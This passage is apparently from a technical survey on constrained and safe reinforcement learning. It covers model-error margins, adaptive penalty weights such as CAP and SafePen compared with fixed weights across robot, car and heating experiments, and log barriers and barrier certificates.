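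The gap in total cost is at most γβ/(1 − γ) times the average error. If a step costs at most 1, β can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so the bound can reach γ/(1 − γ)² times the average error, or 9,900 times at γ = 0.99. An average error of 1% then gives a margin of 99, although no policy can have a total cost above 100.

A gap close to this size can occur. Suppose the model predicts no violations, but each real step has a 1% chance of leading to a forbidden state that the system never leaves. The true cost is then about 50. But the bound is much too high when mistakes have only brief consequences. If the designer knew that the expected future cost never exceeded 5 from any state, she could set β to 5 instead of 100, making the margin 20 times smaller.

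### How cautious the guaranteed margin is

The lemma requires a bound on D, which the agent cannot observe. For a system with finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues derive one from the number of times n(s, a) that the agent has tried action a in state s:

u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8 n(s, a)) × ln(4|S||A| / δ) )

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails somewhere. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that meets the budget in the model with the margin γβu included also meets it in the real system. Because the guarantee covers all policies, it holds for whichever one the optimiser picks, even if that policy was picked because the model underestimates its cost.

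A corollary extends this to all K episodes of training by replacing δ with δ/K. K appears only inside the logarithm, so u grows slowly with the number of episodes. With 64 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, covering 30 episodes instead of one raises u by about 16%. Ma and colleagues call this a guarantee of zero training violations, where a violation is a policy whose expected cost exceeds the budget, not a visit to a forbidden state.

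The margin itself is enormous. For the same 64 states, 4 actions and δ, and a cost of at most 1 per step, it is as follows:

| Visits to each state-action pair | Error bound u | Margin per step, γ = 0.9 | Margin per step, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 8.0 | 88 |
| 10,000 | 0.089 | 0.80 | 8.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0089 | 0.080 | 0.88 |

With 100 visits, the bound is close to its maximum of 1, so it barely limits how wrong the model could be. With 10,000 visits the model is fairly accurate, but at γ = 0.99 the margin is still 8.8 times the highest possible cost of a step, so no policy can meet a budget that rules anything out. If the budget allows an average cost of 0.1 per step, the margin alone exceeds it until the agent has visited every pair about 78 million times.

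Ma and colleagues tested their method on a grid of this size with γ = 0.99 and collected 15,000 samples. If the samples were spread evenly, each pair was visited about 59 times, which puts the bound above 1. The theorem therefore cannot explain any safety they observed there.

### Tuning the margin with κ

Ma and colleagues accept that the theorem's margin may leave no policy that meets the budget. Their practical algorithm, CAP (for "conservative and adaptive penalty"), keeps the idea of the margin but scales it by an adjustable number κ. The constraint becomes

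E_model Σ_t γ^t [c(s_t, a_t) + κu(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d

where d is the budget and u is now any estimate of the model's uncertainty, such as 1/√n(s, a) on the grid. There, CAP starts with a high κ, such as 10, and halves it until some policy meets the constraint. After each episode it sets

κ ← max(0, κ + α(J_c − d))

where α is a step size. In large environments, J_c is the cost of the single episode just run, so the update can be noisy.

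Suppose the budget is 10 and α is 0.5. A fast route has a predicted cost of 8, a total uncertainty of 3 and a true cost of 12. A slow route has a predicted cost of 9, a total uncertainty of 0.5 and a true cost of 9. With κ = 1, the fast route's cost with the margin is 11, which is over budget, so the agent takes the slow route. That episode is 1 under budget, so κ falls to 0.5. The fast route's cost with the margin is now 9.5, so the agent takes it and exceeds the budget by 2. This raises κ to 1.5, which rules out the fast route again. In practice, the new data would also improve the model's prediction for the fast route, and the cycle might end there.

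The rule that Ma and colleagues call proportional-integral control has only an integral term, since κ is a running sum of past excesses. Without a proportional term, κ can lag behind the cost and overshoot, as a Lagrange multiplier does. In their experiments with continuous states and images, they also pass the update through Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients. The first update then changes κ by about the same amount whether the episode's cost was 1 or 100 over budget.

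If the budget is zero, κ can never fall, just as a multiplier can't under a strict ban. Otherwise, κ keeps falling as long as episodes stay under budget, which pushes the policy towards the limit.

The theorem does not cover a κ tuned this way, because it requires the margin to exceed the effect of the model's error for every state and action. The update uses only the total cost of the episodes so far, so a κ that suits slow driving may be far too small for the first fast manoeuvre. The rule also detects that κ is too small only when a real episode exceeds the budget, which is what the margin was meant to prevent.

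The choice of u also matters. For continuous states, CAP uses the largest standard deviation that any network in its ensemble predicts, which measures noise and can be small where the model has no data. For images, it uses the disagreement between networks. A larger κ can correct u if u ranks the errors correctly but is too small by a constant factor, as ensemble disagreement roughly was in Singh's one-step test on the four-legged robot. No value of κ helps where the model is wrong and u is zero.

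### A weight on uncertainty and a weight on cost

It is easy to confuse κ with a Lagrange multiplier λ, because both rise after episodes that exceed the budget. An algorithm could use both and maximise

reward − λ(predicted cost + κ × uncertainty − budget)

Suppose the model predicts no violation on an icy road where it has little data. With κ = 0, the predicted cost is zero, so even a huge λ does not discourage the agent from driving there, but raising κ does. On a familiar road where the model correctly predicts a collision, the uncertainty is close to zero, so κ has almost no effect. The agent then avoids the collision only if λ is large enough or the algorithm enforces the budget in some other way.

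CAP does the latter and has no weight on cost. On the grid, it solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, one of which is the budget. For continuous actions, it uses constrained cross-entropy planning.

### Constrained cross-entropy planning

The ordinary cross-entropy method searches for a good sequence of actions by repeated sampling. It draws many sequences from a Gaussian distribution, keeps the best ones (the elite), fits a new Gaussian to them and repeats. The constrained version changes how it selects the elite. In CAP, each round works as follows:

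1. The planner samples N action sequences, for example 500.
2. It simulates each one in the learned model and adds up the reward and the cost, including the margin.
3. If at least E sequences (for example 50) meet the budget, it keeps the E of these with the highest reward.
4. Otherwise, it keeps the E sequences with the lowest cost and ignores reward.
5. It fits the Gaussian to the sequences it kept.

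After a fixed number of rounds, the planner returns the mean of the last Gaussian. The mean of several safe sequences may be unsafe. For example, if half of the elite sequences steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, their mean leads straight into it.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, avoid this by returning the best sequence in the elite, which the planner has already simulated. The agent executes the first action in that sequence and then plans again. They add a margin without using κ, by counting a step as a violation if any network in the ensemble predicts one. This assumes that at least one network predicts each real violation.

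Liu and colleagues also explain why selecting safe sequences first works better than subtracting a large penalty from the reward. Suppose the planner keeps 12 sequences but has sampled only 4 safe ones. With a penalty, the other 8 places go to unsafe sequences, which dominate the new Gaussian, so the next round produces more unsafe ones. Their method fits the Gaussian to the 4 safe sequences alone. CAP would fill the remaining places with the lowest-cost unsafe sequences, so it keeps some of this bias. But a Gaussian fitted to only one or two sequences has little spread left for the search to continue.

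In simulated navigation tasks, their planner committed 16 violations in the first 10,000 training steps on the easier task for a point-shaped robot, compared with 184 for the penalty version with the same kind of model. On the harder task, their planner committed 231 violations and the penalty version 746. Their planner earned slightly less reward.

These planners predict only a short way ahead, 8 steps for Liu and colleagues and 12 or 30 for CAP, and the margin does not protect against a violation after the last predicted step.

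### Margins for continuous systems

Total variation is a poor measure of error when states are continuous. If the car will stop 12.00 metres from the crossing and the model predicts with certainty that it will stop at 12.01 metres, the total variation distance is 1, the same as for a completely wrong prediction. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and is one centimetre in this example.

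Their lemma has the same structure, but replaces β with a constant L, the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states. The margin is therefore small when small errors have little effect on future cost. But at the edge of the irrecoverable region, a difference of one centimetre can determine whether the car stops in time. If the system has no noise, the future cost jumps there, so no finite L exists.

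The factor 1/(1 − γ) is also a problem here. The lemma requires a margin of γL times the distance at each step, but As and colleagues add γL/(1 − γ) times the distance, which is 100 times the required margin when γ = 0.99. The larger margin is still safe, and the excess matters little in practice because their algorithm replaces the whole term with a tuned constant times the disagreement between simulators.

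The policy trains entirely in these simulators, which differ in physical properties such as friction. As and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. Policies trained on varied simulators without the margin met the budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both robots, while those trained with the margin stayed within it. On the car, the margin even increased the reward, because the policy drove more slowly and did not overshoot the target.

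Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, derive the weight on uncertainty for a system with Gaussian noise:

λ = C γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √m) b/σ

C is an upper bound on the cost per step, m is the number of state variables, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The true dynamics must lie within b model standard deviations of the model's prediction. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, m = 4, b = 3 and σ = 0.1, the weight is about 8,900, so an uncertainty of 0.001 adds 8.9 to the cost of each step. More noise reduces the weight because it makes the real and predicted distributions overlap more.

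The method adds this margin to the predicted cost of a cautious policy that is assumed to be safe from the start. The agent follows its new policy only while the cost so far, plus the cautious policy's predicted remaining cost and the margin, stays below the budget. The margin therefore has to cover only the next action and the return to cautious behaviour, not everything the new policy might do later. In a cart-pole test, larger weights on the margin kept the cost within the budget more consistently, while smaller ones gave higher rewards.

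A margin also raises the predicted cost of uncertain states, which discourages the agent from visiting them and collecting the data that would shrink the margin. Wendl and colleagues add a reward bonus for visiting uncertain states, while still using the margin to limit the cost. Vignola and colleagues argue that such bonuses need careful tuning and that existing margins are too conservative. They instead require each policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty. This requirement has no effect if the policy with the highest reward already meets it.

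They also replace the step-by-step margin. Their algorithm samples many possible models and requires the policy to meet a slightly reduced budget in every one. If one of the samples is within ζ of the real dynamics everywhere, it is enough to reduce the budget by

ζ √m T² C/σ

where T is the length of the episode and C is now exactly the maximum cost per step. The T² corresponds to the double factor 1/(1 − γ) in the lemma, since the model can be wrong at any of T steps and each error can affect the cost of up to T more. For 25 steps and the values above, a reduction of 0.05 requires ζ = 0.000004, and the number of samples that guarantees such a close match can be huge. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice. On two simulated tasks, their method stayed within the budget throughout training, while applying the constraint only to the average model led to violations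 on both.

The margin can also depend on the model's recent errors. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the predicted range when the true outcome falls outside it too often and narrows it otherwise. Unlike κ, this range can widen before any episode exceeds the budget, because the method checks a prediction at every step. But it controls how often predictions miss over time, so the misses may still occur in the few steps near the constraint boundary.

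## How fixed and adaptive weights compare in experiments

Researchers measure violations in different units, and the choice of unit can change which method looks safer. They can count the steps the system spends in forbidden states, the episodes with at least one such step, or the training runs with at least one such episode. When Polymenakos and colleagues trained the swimming robot with a low fixed penalty weight, it exceeded its joint limits on 24% of steps but in 74% of episodes. Steps are the better unit if damage builds up over time, and episodes are better if a single violation can break the robot.

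Violation counts are comparable only per real interaction, meaning an episode on the real system or the simulator that stands in for it. An algorithm that blocks many policies, or stops once it has learned the task, has fewer opportunities to collide. An agent that has learned very little may not violate any constraints. For example, Ma and colleagues trained the simulated robot HalfCheetah to run under a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian, a model-free algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier, had no violations in its first 100 episodes because the robot could not yet run fast enough to break the limit. Over 1,000 episodes, it broke the limit in 108.

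A method with a lower average cost can still have worse rare episodes. On a car-navigation task, *Saute RL* reports an average cost per episode of 13.7 with a PID-controlled weight and 16.7 with the plain multiplier update. But the costliest 1% of episodes cost at least 83 with PID and 64 with the plain update, compared with 68 for an agent that ignored the constraint. The frequency of violations can also be misleading. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies for a simulated four-legged robot. One exceeded its budget in 18% of episodes and the other in 36%, but the first overshot by twice as much each time, so the average excess was about the same.

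If no violations occur in 240 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about 1.25%, because at that rate there is still about a 5% chance of seeing none. Trials within a training run are not independent, because successive policies share data and a model. If the 240 trials come from 16 runs of 15, and each run is either safe throughout or unsafe throughout, the upper limit rises to 17%.

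### SafePen at the junction

In their main junction test, Polymenakos and colleagues compared SafePen with PILCO plus a fixed, bell-shaped collision penalty, the method used to teach the robot arm to stack blocks. They trained each version 48 times, with up to 15 interactions per run. The task cost measures only how well the first car gets past the junction, not whether it collides. Lower is better.

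| Penalty weight | Collisions | Interactions | Collision rate | Average task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (SafePen) | 30 | 526 | 5.7% | 8.89 |
| Fixed at 1 | 614 | 720 | 85% | 5.06 |
| Fixed at 10 | 32 | 720 | 4.4% | 9.87 |
| Fixed at 20 | 81 | 720 | 11% | 9.96 |

The best fixed weight was no less safe than the adaptive one. Chance alone could easily produce the gap between 4.4% and 5.7%, even if all the interactions were independent. But the adaptive weight had a 10% lower task cost.

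SafePen had more collisions per interaction than the fixed weight of 10 but slightly fewer per run, averaging 0.63 against 0.67, because it ran fewer policies. The comparison per interaction may also be biased towards the fixed weight, because the fixed weight used all 15 interactions in every run, and more of them may have come late in training, when the model was better.

Raising the fixed weight from 10 to 20 more than doubled the collision rate, although a heavier penalty might be expected to make the policy more cautious. The heavier penalty may have made the objective harder to optimise, so the optimiser more often stopped at a poor policy.

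A second test, which used the same bell-shaped penalty throughout, helps show which parts of SafePen matter. It included PenCheck, which checks policies and raises the weight but never lowers it.

| Version | Starting weight | Collisions | Collision rate | Average task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 5 | 36 in 240 | 15% | 7.54 |
| Fixed weight | 10 | 0 in 240 | 0% | 13.31 |
| PenCheck | 5 | 0 in 138 | 0% | 14.45 |
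| SafePen | 5 | 1 in 97 | 1.0% | 14.51 |
| SafePen | 10 | 2 in 138 | 1.4% | 12.66 |

With a starting weight of 5, checking policies and raising the weight cut the collision rate from 15% to zero. Also letting the weight fall improved neither safety nor task cost from that start. The safety gain therefore comes from the check and the increases together. The test cannot separate their effects, because an optimiser that restarts with the same weight may well propose the same blocked policy again. A fixed weight of 10 also eliminated the collisions, without any check and at a lower task cost than PenCheck.

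The fixed weight of 10 led to collisions in 4.4% of interactions in the first test and none in the second. If each interaction carried an independent 4.4% risk, the chance of no collisions in the second test's 240 interactions would be about 1 in 55,000. The collisions may have clustered in a few bad runs. If all 32 came from 3 of the 48 runs, there would be a 36% chance that another 16 runs contained no bad one. The average task cost also rose from 9.87 in the first test to 13.31 in the second, so the settings probably changed too. Results are therefore comparable only within a test, and a difference of one or two collisions is no evidence of a difference in risk.

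Polymenakos and colleagues also counted collisions when they compared four terms for the weight to multiply. The rates per interaction were 3.7% for the predicted probability of a safe trajectory, 2.4% for its logarithm, 3.5% for the sum of the per-step probabilities and 1.9% for the bell-shaped penalty. All four are well below the tolerated 10%, but each term had only 4 to 12 collisions, too few to rank them. The bell-shaped penalty doesn't measure the probability of a collision, yet it produced a controller in every run and its collision rate was no higher than the others. This suggests that the choice of term in the objective matters less for safety when a separate check uses the probability itself.

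### Heating two rooms and swimming

In the building task, Polymenakos and colleagues controlled the temperature of two simulated rooms that share an air supply. The first room starts at 15°C and has to reach 20°C. The second starts at 20°C and must stay below 20.5°C, so heating the first room too aggressively violates the constraint. The researchers gave each algorithm 72 hours of initial data and then five 12-hour episodes, and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

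Plain PILCO, which ignored the constraint, violated it in 4.5 of the 5 episodes on average. Neither SafePen nor a fixed weight of 2 violated the constraint in 50 episodes. SafePen kept the temperatures about as close to the target as plain PILCO, with a typical error of 0.95°C compared with 0.94°C. The fixed weight had an error of 1.24°C, although Polymenakos and colleagues had tuned the shape and weight of its penalty as well as they could.

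This result may have more to do with the shape of the penalty than with adaptation. SafePen used the sum of the per-step probabilities of being safe, while the fixed version used a bell-shaped penalty, which also penalises safe states near the limit. The target here is only half a degree below the limit, so the bell-shaped penalty could have pushed the second room's temperature below the target. An experiment with a fixed weight on the sum of probabilities would have tested this.

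The trade-off is clearer for the swimming robot. After the initial random episodes, each algorithm had ten interactions, and the table shows the highest return among them. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Penalty weight | Violating episodes in 10 | Violating steps in 250 | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 7.4 | 59.2 | 10.63 |
| Fixed at 10 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.80 |
| Adaptive (SafePen) | 1.0 | 3.2 | 7.63 |

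The fixed weight of 10 was safer, but SafePen's adaptive weight gave a 59% higher return. Accepting more risk explains only part of SafePen's advantage. If a designer picked one of the two fixed weights at random for each run, with odds that gave an average of one violating episode, the average best return would be only about 5.4, compared with SafePen's 7.63. A fixed weight between 1 and 10 could do better than this mixture, but Polymenakos and colleagues report none for this task. They also don't state that the episode with the best return had to stay within the joint limits.

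### CAP on random grids

Ma and colleagues tested CAP on 100 randomly generated grids. On each grid, the agent computed a policy 30 times and collected 500 samples each time. With adaptive κ, no policy exceeded the budget. With fixed κ, an average of 0.7 policies per grid exceeded it at κ = 0.1, 2.2 at 0.05, 6.0 at 0.01 and 10.2 at zero. The adaptive version also earned more than every fixed version except κ = 0.

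From the second episode on, every fixed version stayed within the budget on average over the 100 grids, so the average costs would not have revealed these violations, which kept accumulating on individual grids. For κ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the number of violations was 2.5, more than three times the mean. This suggests that a few grids accounted for most of the violations, since a value of κ that suits one grid can be too small for another.

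The comparison is uneven because CAP's initial search starts at κ = 10, while the largest fixed value was 0.1. The search fits κ to each grid before training starts, so it may account for much of CAP's advantage. Running the same search and then holding κ constant would show how much the later updates contribute.

The count of zero is also puzzling, because Ma and colleagues note in an appendix that the adaptive version's average return in the first iteration was higher than the optimal policy's, and suggest that it may have violated the constraint there. No policy within the budget can beat the optimal one, so if those returns are exact, at least one first policy exceeded the budget. The count may therefore leave out the first policy.

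### CAP on a running robot and a racing car

In the two larger tests, Ma and colleagues trained HalfCheetah for 100 episodes and a racing car for 200. HalfCheetah's cost is its speed, and its budget of 152 is half the average speed of an agent trained without a limit. The car learns from images. It incurs a cost of 1 whenever a wheel skids, and its budget is zero.

| κ | HalfCheetah: violating episodes in 100 | HalfCheetah: return | Car-Racing: violating episodes in 200 | Car-Racing: return |
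|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1.7 | 1,456 | 93.3 | 21.7 |
| 0 | 80 | 1,588 | 184 | 26.9 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 1,774 | 149 | 35.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,093 | 30.3 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 0 | −37 | 52 | 1.0 |

A fixed κ of 1 was safer than the adaptive κ on both tasks, but it earned 25% less reward on HalfCheetah and 71% less on Car-Racing. The HalfCheetah result is expected, because the adaptive κ also started at 1 and the update rule lowers it whenever an episode is under budget, which lets the robot run faster. By the end of training, the adaptive version's cost was 144, close to the limit of 152, while the fixed version's was 112. Smaller fixed values earned more than the adaptive version only when they exceeded the budget.

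On Car-Racing, the starting value probably matters more. The adaptive κ began at 0.1, and a fixed value of 0.1 led to violations in three-quarters of episodes. Adam normally changes κ by at most about the learning rate per update, 0.01 here, so with one update per episode κ would need about 90 episodes to rise from 0.1 to 1. Starting κ higher might therefore have avoided many of the 93 episodes with violations.

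Ma and colleagues argue that the adaptive version accumulated violations more slowly than any other version that learned non-trivial driving. That comparison excludes κ = 1, whose return of 6.2 is not far above the 3.9 from random actions. Methods with adaptive weights can also fail to learn to drive. PPO-Lagrangian ended with the car standing still, which can happen when a zero budget keeps the multiplier from falling.

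### Comparisons without a learned model

Other experiments directly compare a fixed weight with one that responds to observed costs, in algorithms that don't use a learned model to predict violations. Model error therefore doesn't affect these comparisons.

The most thorough search for good fixed weights is by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of their work on multiplier updates. They trained a simulated robot on four navigation tasks with a budget of 25. For each task they tried 25 fixed multipliers with ten random seeds each, for a total of 1,000 training runs of ten million steps each. The best multiplier differed between tasks, and multipliers above the best one gave lower returns.

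The plain multiplier update matched the best fixed weight on two tasks and earned more reward on the other two. With the best fixed weight, the return rose gradually and the robot was cautious throughout training. With the adaptive weight, the robot first learned to earn reward and then corrected its behaviour to meet the budget. This order is acceptable in a simulator but not on a machine that a collision can damage. After first reaching the budget under the plain update, the robot still exceeded it between 21% and 47% of the time during training, depending on the task.

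Spoor and colleagues do not know whether the advantage on the two harder tasks extends to other tasks. It may have arisen because return rose almost in proportion to cost on these two. When that happens, a fixed weight has trouble holding a policy at the budget, as in the two-action example, while a weight that keeps changing can hold the cost near it. However, training had not fully converged on one of the two tasks.

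*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) used multipliers that can only rise. The agent controls the output of a simulated nuclear plant to follow demand for power while keeping two temperatures within limits. In 30 test episodes, the agent with adaptive weights violated the limits 0.15% of the time. With fixed weights, the rates were 37% at a weight of 0.1, 9.2% at 0.2, 0.39% at 0.3, 0.33% at 0.4 and 0.49% at 0.5.

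Most of the benefit thus came from choosing a weight of at least 0.3, and the remaining gap is small. The adaptive version also learned a separate weight for each temperature, while each fixed version seems to have used one value for both. The result is consistent with the junction test, where a weight that could only rise did as well as one that could also fall. Sun and colleagues trained the agent on a fast approximation fitted to data from a detailed simulator. When they ran it on the detailed simulator, its actions began to oscillate as a temperature approached its limit, which destabilised other parts of the plant. The learned weights did not protect against this difference between the two models.

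Kwon and colleagues compare the two kinds of weight on the same trained networks, so differences in training don't affect the comparison. They train the policy offline on recorded behaviour, then test it on new tasks without further training. A multiplier makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. The adaptive version starts at zero and changes after each episode according to the observed cost. For the fixed version, they tested eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks and chose the one with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce the return.

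Compared with the fixed weight, the adaptive weight reduced the share of episodes over budget from 19.0% to 18.0% in a grid world, from 18.7% to 16.4% in a car-navigation task and from 18.0% to 15.8% on HalfCheetah. The share was unchanged on a second navigation task and rose from 17.4% to 18.4% on the four-legged robot. Returns were 1% lower on HalfCheetah, 5% lower on the car task and about the same or higher on the other three tasks. These differences are weak evidence because they are small and come from three training seeds.

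The results also depend on the size of the weight. On the car task and HalfCheetah, the adaptive weight typically peaked at several times the fixed value of 0.3, while on the four-legged robot it stayed below the fixed value of 10. On these tasks, the version with the larger weight had fewer violations. Kwon and colleagues did not test a fixed weight equal to the average adaptive one, so adaptation may have helped only by changing the weight's average size.

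A fixed weight can also do as well as an adaptive one or better. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) found this on two test problems with four seeds, while searching for good designs under constraints without reinforcement learning. It explains that early estimates of how many designs meet the constraints are noisy, and the adaptive weight reacts to the noise. The same could happen to κ when it responds to the cost of a single episode.

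### Paying for the search

These comparisons usually don't count the constraint violations that occur while the designer searches for the best fixed weight. At the junction, fixed weights of 1, 10 and 20 averaged 12.8, 0.7 and 1.7 collisions per run, respectively. A designer who tried each once on a real car should expect about 15 collisions before learning that 10 is the best of the three, compared with an average of 0.6 for a single SafePen run.

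The number of violations during the search for a weight depends on the order in which the designer tries the values. On HalfCheetah, starting with κ = 10 and then trying 1 would have caused no violations. Trying 0.1 next would have caused 70, so the designer would have needed to stop at 1 or reduce κ in smaller steps to avoid them. CAP's updates do something similar within a single run, and SafePen's recommended high starting weight follows the same logic. If a good simulator is available, the search can be done there and requires only computation, although the best weight may be different on the real system.

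Adaptive weights need tuning as well. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, warns that the multiplier's starting value and learning rate often need manual adjustment. The agent may earn little reward if either is too high, and may violate the constraint if either is too low. Published comparisons rarely count the violations that occur during this tuning either.

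The fixed weights tested are also often a factor of ten apart, and results differ so much between neighbouring values that a better one may lie between them. In CAP's HalfCheetah results, the number of violating episodes falls from 70 at κ = 0.1 to none at κ = 1. No fixed value between the two was tested, but the adaptive version could reach any value in that range. Averages such as 1.7 and 93.3 also suggest only three runs of each version, which is too few to estimate how often training goes badly.

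### Robustness and peak performance

The evidence for adaptive weights is strongest when the designer has no good starting value. At the junction, doubling the fixed weight from 5 to 10 cut the collision rate from 15% to zero, while SafePen's rate stayed between 1% and 1.5% whether it started at 5 or 10. No single fixed κ worked on every random grid. But the experiments tested only a narrow range of starting values, and the Car-Racing results show that a poor starting value can still hurt performance if the weight adapts slowly.

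There is much less evidence that an adaptive weight beats a well-chosen fixed one. The two were about equally safe in the main junction test and in the heating task. On the swimming robot and HalfCheetah, the adaptive weight gave higher reward but more violations than the most cautious fixed weight that still let the agent learn the task. A designer who wants fewer violations than the tolerated rate has to set a stricter limit, because the adaptive rule will use most of the risk she allows.

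The comparison also depends on how peak performance is measured. Spoor and colleagues suggest keeping the best policy from any point in training, which favours a weight that lets the policy explore risky behaviour early and correct it later. Keeping the best policy works when training happens in a simulator and only the chosen policy runs on the real system. The best of many noisy measurements tends to overstate a policy's quality, so the designer needs to test the chosen policy on fresh episodes for both reward and violations. If training happens on the real system, she also has to count the violations that occurred before that policy appeared.

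## Barrier functions

Barriers act while the policy is still safe, whereas most penalties start to act when it violates the constraint. The name refers to two different tools. A log barrier is a penalty term in the objective that grows without limit as the policy approaches the constraint boundary from inside. Barrier certificates and control barrier functions are functions of the state that designers use to prove that the system stays in a safe region, or to choose actions that keep it there.

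### Log barriers in the objective

For a cost budget d, a log barrier changes the objective to

J + (1/t) log(d − J_c)

where J is the expected reward, J_c the expected cost and t a positive constant. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget. Each extra unit of cost lowers the objective at a rate of 1/(t(d − J_c)), so the barrier acts as a penalty weight that rises as the remaining budget shrinks:

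| Budget left | Weight, t = 20 | Weight, t = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 2 |

Interior-point policy optimisation (*IPO*, 2019) adds this term to the objective of PPO, a popular model-free algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 for each metre it drives towards a limit, with a log barrier on the distance left. The car stops where the weight equals 1, which is 5 centimetres before the limit for t = 20 and 2 centimetres before it for t = 50. With a quadratic penalty, it would stop past the limit. *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (2018), which uses a log barrier to limit the size of PPO's updates, draws the same contrast.

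A log barrier also works where no fixed weight does. In the two-action example with a budget of 0.5, the only best policy for t = 20 picks the costly action with probability 0.45. It is unique because the barrier's weight on cost depends on the policy's average cost. This policy earns 0.05 less than the budget allows, and raising t to 50 reduces the loss to 0.02.

A larger t makes the optimisation problem harder. Belouadah and colleagues say that it makes the gradients near the boundary steeper. At a given distance from the boundary, a larger t makes the barrier's gradient smaller, as the table shows, but the policy settles closer to the boundary, where the gradient changes more abruptly. If the car moves 1 centimetre beyond its stopping point, the weight rises from 1 to 1.25 for t = 20 and from 1 to 2 for t = 50.

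### How a policy gets across a log barrier

When a policy is over budget, its remaining budget is negative and has no real logarithm, so the objective has no value and no gradient that could be used to reduce the cost. *Parallel Optimization of Polynomials for Large-scale Problems in Stability and Control* (2017) therefore lists a feasible starting point among the inputs of an interior-point algorithm, the classical method that uses such barriers. A log barrier also cannot be used with a budget of zero, because costs cannot be negative and so no policy has any budget left.

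Even from a safe start, the optimiser can cross the limit because it moves in discrete steps. If the car is 90 centimetres from the limit and t = 20, the gradient of the whole objective is 0.94, so an update with a step size of 1 puts the car 4 centimetres past the limit. From 1 millimetre before the limit, the same step size would move the car back 49 metres.

Shorter steps can prevent this. If the cost rises by at most L per unit of change in the policy's parameters, a step shorter than (d − J_c)/L cannot use up the remaining budget. But L is hard to find for a neural network, and J_c is only an estimate. Suppose the cost over ten episodes averages 9, with a standard deviation of 5, against a budget of 10. The standard error is 1.6, so the policy may already be over budget. A conservative algorithm would calculate the step from a lower confidence limit on the remaining budget, and slow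 down or stop as that limit approached zero.

Model error causes the same problem when the cost comes from rollouts. If the model underestimates the cost by 1, a policy with a predicted 0.5 left in its budget is already 0.5 over, but the barrier with t = 20 has a weight of only 0.1 there. The gap that the barrier leaves depends on t and the reward, not on the model's accuracy, so the designer still needs a model-error margin, which can be added to J_c inside the logarithm.

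Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a barrier that stays finite past the boundary. With g = J_c − d, they subtract

- −(1/τ) log(−g) if g ≤ −1/τ²
- τg − (1/τ) log(1/τ²) + 1/τ otherwise

where τ plays the role of t. For τ = 20, the logarithm gives way to a straight line at 0.0025 below the budget, where both have a slope of 20. A policy that is over budget now has a gradient back towards safety. However, the line is a linear penalty with a fixed weight, so the optimiser will still exceed the budget if an extra unit of cost brings more than 20 units of reward.

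The experiments compared the barrier method with four others on simulated robots with speed limits, using six random seeds. It had the highest average return on all four tasks, and its average cost stayed within every budget. TRPOLag, a model-free algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier, exceeded the budget on three. The barrier method's costs also varied much less. On HalfCheetah, with a budget of 450, its cost was 432 ± 16, compared with 515 ± 294 for TRPOLag. The method also gives a bonus for exploring near the boundary, so the barrier may not account for all of the improvement.

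One of their theoretical claims is that, from any starting policy, the method's total violation falls below that of multiplier methods by an amount that grows without limit. This is too strong, because a multiplier method that soon settles within the budget has a finite total violation, and no method's total can be below zero.

All these barriers limit an average cost, so individual states can still violate the constraint. *Interior Point Methods in Optimal Control* (2023) applies the barrier to each state along a trajectory, adding ε ∫ −log(−g(x(t))) dt to the trajectory's cost, where g is negative on safe states. The integral is infinite if the trajectory spends any length of time outside the safe set. The trajectory can still touch the boundary for an instant, because −log has a finite integral near zero.

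A barrier on the state does not carry over directly to PILCO's Gaussian predictions, because they give every policy some risk of violating the constraints and therefore an infinite expected cost. The designer could instead put the barrier on the predicted probability Q of a safe trajectory, for example as log(Q − 0.9).

### Functions that prove safety

Let h be a function of the state that is non-negative only on safe states. Suppose that whenever h(s_t) ≥ 0, the next state satisfies

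h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η) h(s_t)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. The function may then lose at most a fraction η of its value per step.

If h is non-negative at the start, the system stays safe forever, because h remains non-negative and is non-negative only on safe states. We can show that h remains non-negative by induction. If h(s_t) ≥ 0, then (1 − η)h(s_t) ≥ 0, since 1 − η ≥ 0. h(s_{t+1}) is at least as large as (1 − η)h(s_t), so it is also non-negative.

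If the condition holds under a given policy, h is a barrier certificate for that policy. For h to be a control barrier function, the condition only has to hold for at least one action in each state with h ≥ 0. The controller then has to pick such an action.

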